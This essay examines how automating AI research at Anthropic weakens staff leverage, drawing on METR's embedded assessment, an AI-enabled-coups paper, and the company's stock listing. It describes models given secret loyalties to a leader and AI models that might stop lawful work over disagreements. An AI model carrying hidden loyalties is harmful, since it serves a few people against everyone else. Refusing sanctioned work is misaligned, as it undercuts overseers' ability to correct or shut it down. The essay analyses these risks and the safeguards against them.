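A threat to resign works only while the employer needs the person making it. Automated AI research, in which AI systems research how to build AI with few or no people involved, would reduce that need. If a lab's models could plan, run and interpret their own experiments, a walkout by a tenth of its researchers would hardly slow it down. Lovely wrote in May 2026 that AI workers' power was near its peak.

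The argument depends on AI replacing researchers, but most of the published evidence is about AI making them faster. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing about eight times as much code a day as they once had. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. The company has said that Claude leads a quarter of the work on its next models, which is closer to replacement. But AI-led research used only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the July sample week, so people probably still directed most of the experiments that needed a lot of compute.

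### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

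METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, where a program or another model can grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

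Part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 might also make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

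METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October, though Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, which would mean Anthropic was still speeding up partly by adding people.

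Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's finding that AI still needed people for major advances in the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that AI could soon contribute such advances. METR found no bottleneck holding progress back.

Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outsider would need to judge how soon Anthropic could manage with fewer researchers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed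 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. As a result, no outsider has confirmed the company's figure of 6% for safety, even though evaluators spent eleven weeks on site.

### Faster researchers and fewer researchers

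For a lab to improve its models twice as fast, AI has to speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

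Researchers also need chips to test new methods. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same chips takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra estimates, though she is very uncertain, that AI now multiplies Anthropic's research labour by about ten. Staff answers in informal polls averaged about 12, but staff were rating their own productivity, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

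Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. A lab whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and some of the extra progress is then due to the chips. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of compute. However, the argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and the company has not published enough to show whether it acted on them.

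Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

*L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is compute for research and development. In the same model, the effect of a tenfold increase in labour on staff leverage depends on how AI contributes. If AI only multiplies what people do, losing half the staff halves *L*. If AI does nine tenths of the work unaided, losing half the staff cuts *L* by only 5%. The table shows how much progress slows in each case if the lab keeps the same chips and hires nobody new.

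| Researchers who leave | AI multiplies people's work | AI does 90% of the work unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% slower | 0.6% slower |
| 50% | 32% slower | 3% slower |
| All | Progress stops | 6% slower |

Labour is ten times its old level in both columns, so a measured speed-up alone cannot show how much a lab depends on its staff. METR's finding on autonomy is more useful. It places the most important parts of training closer to the middle column for now. Routine coding may already be closer to the right-hand column. The people who do routine coding would lose their leverage first, and they probably far outnumber those who choose the research directions.

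The move from one column to the other could be quick. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extending a trend line for a year is a crude method, and the last steps to autonomy may be the hardest. But recent errors have been underestimates of progress. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Employees who plan to use their leverage "when it matters" may have a year or two to do so, and the second year is uncertain.

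### A check on leaders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend the argument beyond the labs in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They point out that even dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. If AI could do these jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

The authors are concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the paper, gives three ways such AI would make a coup easier. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could give models secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. The authors think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of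 frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

The argument that leaders need followers is persuasive, but it makes staff sound like a more dependable check than they have been. OpenAI's staff made the strongest threat yet by employees of any lab, and they used it to bring Altman back against the board's wishes. Employees can help a leader escape oversight as well as refuse orders. Still, replacing them with AI would remove any possibility of refusal, and leaders would no longer need to persuade anyone.

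Employees can also tell the public what happens inside a company. The public learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team hadn't received the compute it was promised, and learned about the company's exit agreements, because people inside knew and eventually talked. A research group of ten people and thousands of AI agents would have far fewer potential sources, and the company could more easily work out who had spoken to a journalist.

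Anthropic's August risk report is a small example of what a witness can add. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and, Brinsa writes, called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Someone who had read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

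Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards that would partly do the job of a reluctant or talkative employee:

- Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, and let independent groups test whether they do.
- Auditors should examine models, training data and training code for secret loyalties.
- Security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from getting a version of a model without its safeguards.
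- Labs should share information about their models' capabilities and their use of compute, and give several independent parties access to their best systems.
- Governments should require these measures, build up their own technical expertise and buy military AI from more than one supplier. No one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup.

Most of these measures would be easier to put in place now, while labs still need many people who could insist on them. Embedded evaluators are a start, but METR's experience shows how much they depend on the lab that hosts them. Anthropic could redact the findings and cancel the compute check, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of METR's team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Employees can go to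 the press without anyone's permission, though the legal risk can be high.

### What could make influence last longer

The experts who remain could become more valuable for a time. If AI multiplies a researcher's work by ten, a lab loses ten times as much labour when that researcher leaves. If one step in training still needs human judgment, the few people who can do it may be able to delay everything else. A group of 20 can also agree on a demand more easily than a group of 2,000.

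But the same scarcity helps management, because a lab can afford to pay 20 people almost anything and can choose them partly for their loyalty. They would also be the most closely involved in the lab's plans, and perhaps the least likely to object. It seems likely that a handful of researchers will briefly have more power than ever, but there is little reason to expect them to use it as the wider staff would want.

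Compute may come to limit AI research more than labour does. In Greenblatt's model, ten times as much labour produces only about 3.5 times as much software progress if the chips stay the same. Labs would then automate their research more slowly than the growth in AI labour suggests, which would give staff more time. But each departure hurts a lab less while chips are scarce. Influence would pass to the executives who divide the compute and to the suppliers and governments that can withhold it. Tadepalli argues that the importance of research compute favours rules that restrict it.

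Models might also refuse some orders, as Davidson and colleagues want them to. This could preserve part of the check, since a leader who depends on AI workers would need their compliance. But developers decide what models refuse, and someone who controls training could remove the refusals. Thousands of copies of the same model will also tend to comply or refuse together, unlike human staff, among whom one objector can bring in others.

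An AI model's refusal to help with a coup would not help an employee who thinks a lawful training run is reckless. Most safety researchers would worry about a model that stopped work over such disagreements, because they want people to be able to correct AI systems and shut them down. Refusals could guard against the worst abuses of power, but they cannot replace staff who can argue about pace and priorities.

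### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Staff are becoming richer just as AI may be making them less necessary. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and employees could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. The average is nearly $44 million each, a tenth of which would be more than $4 million. Individual holdings vary widely, and some of the equity may not have vested.

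Staff who can sell their shares risk much less money by leaving or criticising the company. When Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, he thought he was giving up 85% of his family's wealth. An Anthropic employee who has already sold shares has money that the company cannot take away, and could live through a long strike without a donor's help. A listed company also cannot exclude former staff from share sales, as OpenAI once threatened to do.

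Axios has described OpenAI as heading for a stock market listing too. Until then, its staff depend on tender offers arranged by the company to sell their shares, so a listing would probably make them more independent than another promise about exit terms would.

But employees who could sell only a tenth on the first day still had nine tenths of their holding tied to the share price. A campaign to halt training could cost each of them millions of dollars, and anyone with unvested shares has a reason to stay quiet until they vest. Wealth also makes it easier to retire quietly. If the most worried employees do that, the lab loses the people most likely to object, and management faces less pressure.

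The listing also gives executives new shareholders to please. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion. Even if the company received all of it, that would cover only about a fifth of the $441 billion it owes under compute contracts it cannot cancel. The new shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders, but Anthropic has good reasons to care about the share price because it may need to sell more shares and already pays its staff partly in them.

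Anthropic's listing has not stopped it from slowing down so far. Amodei announced a delay to its next pre-training run on 30 November, eleven days after trading began. This is only modest evidence that public investors will tolerate a pause, because the delay was short and the company had just raised money. A longer pause during a bad quarter would be a more serious test.

Disclosure duties may help make up for the loss of witnesses. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about important risks, and can face lawsuits if it misleads them. Anthropic said in its listing documents that it might "imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Investors and the public learned this at the same time, without a leak.

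These duties cover only what matters to shareholders, which is narrower than what matters to everyone else. A listing gives a company another reason to keep employees quiet, because a post about an unreleased model can move the share price. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An engineer who believes Anthropic has misled investors about how much research its models now do has stronger legal protection than one who thinks the research is going too fast.
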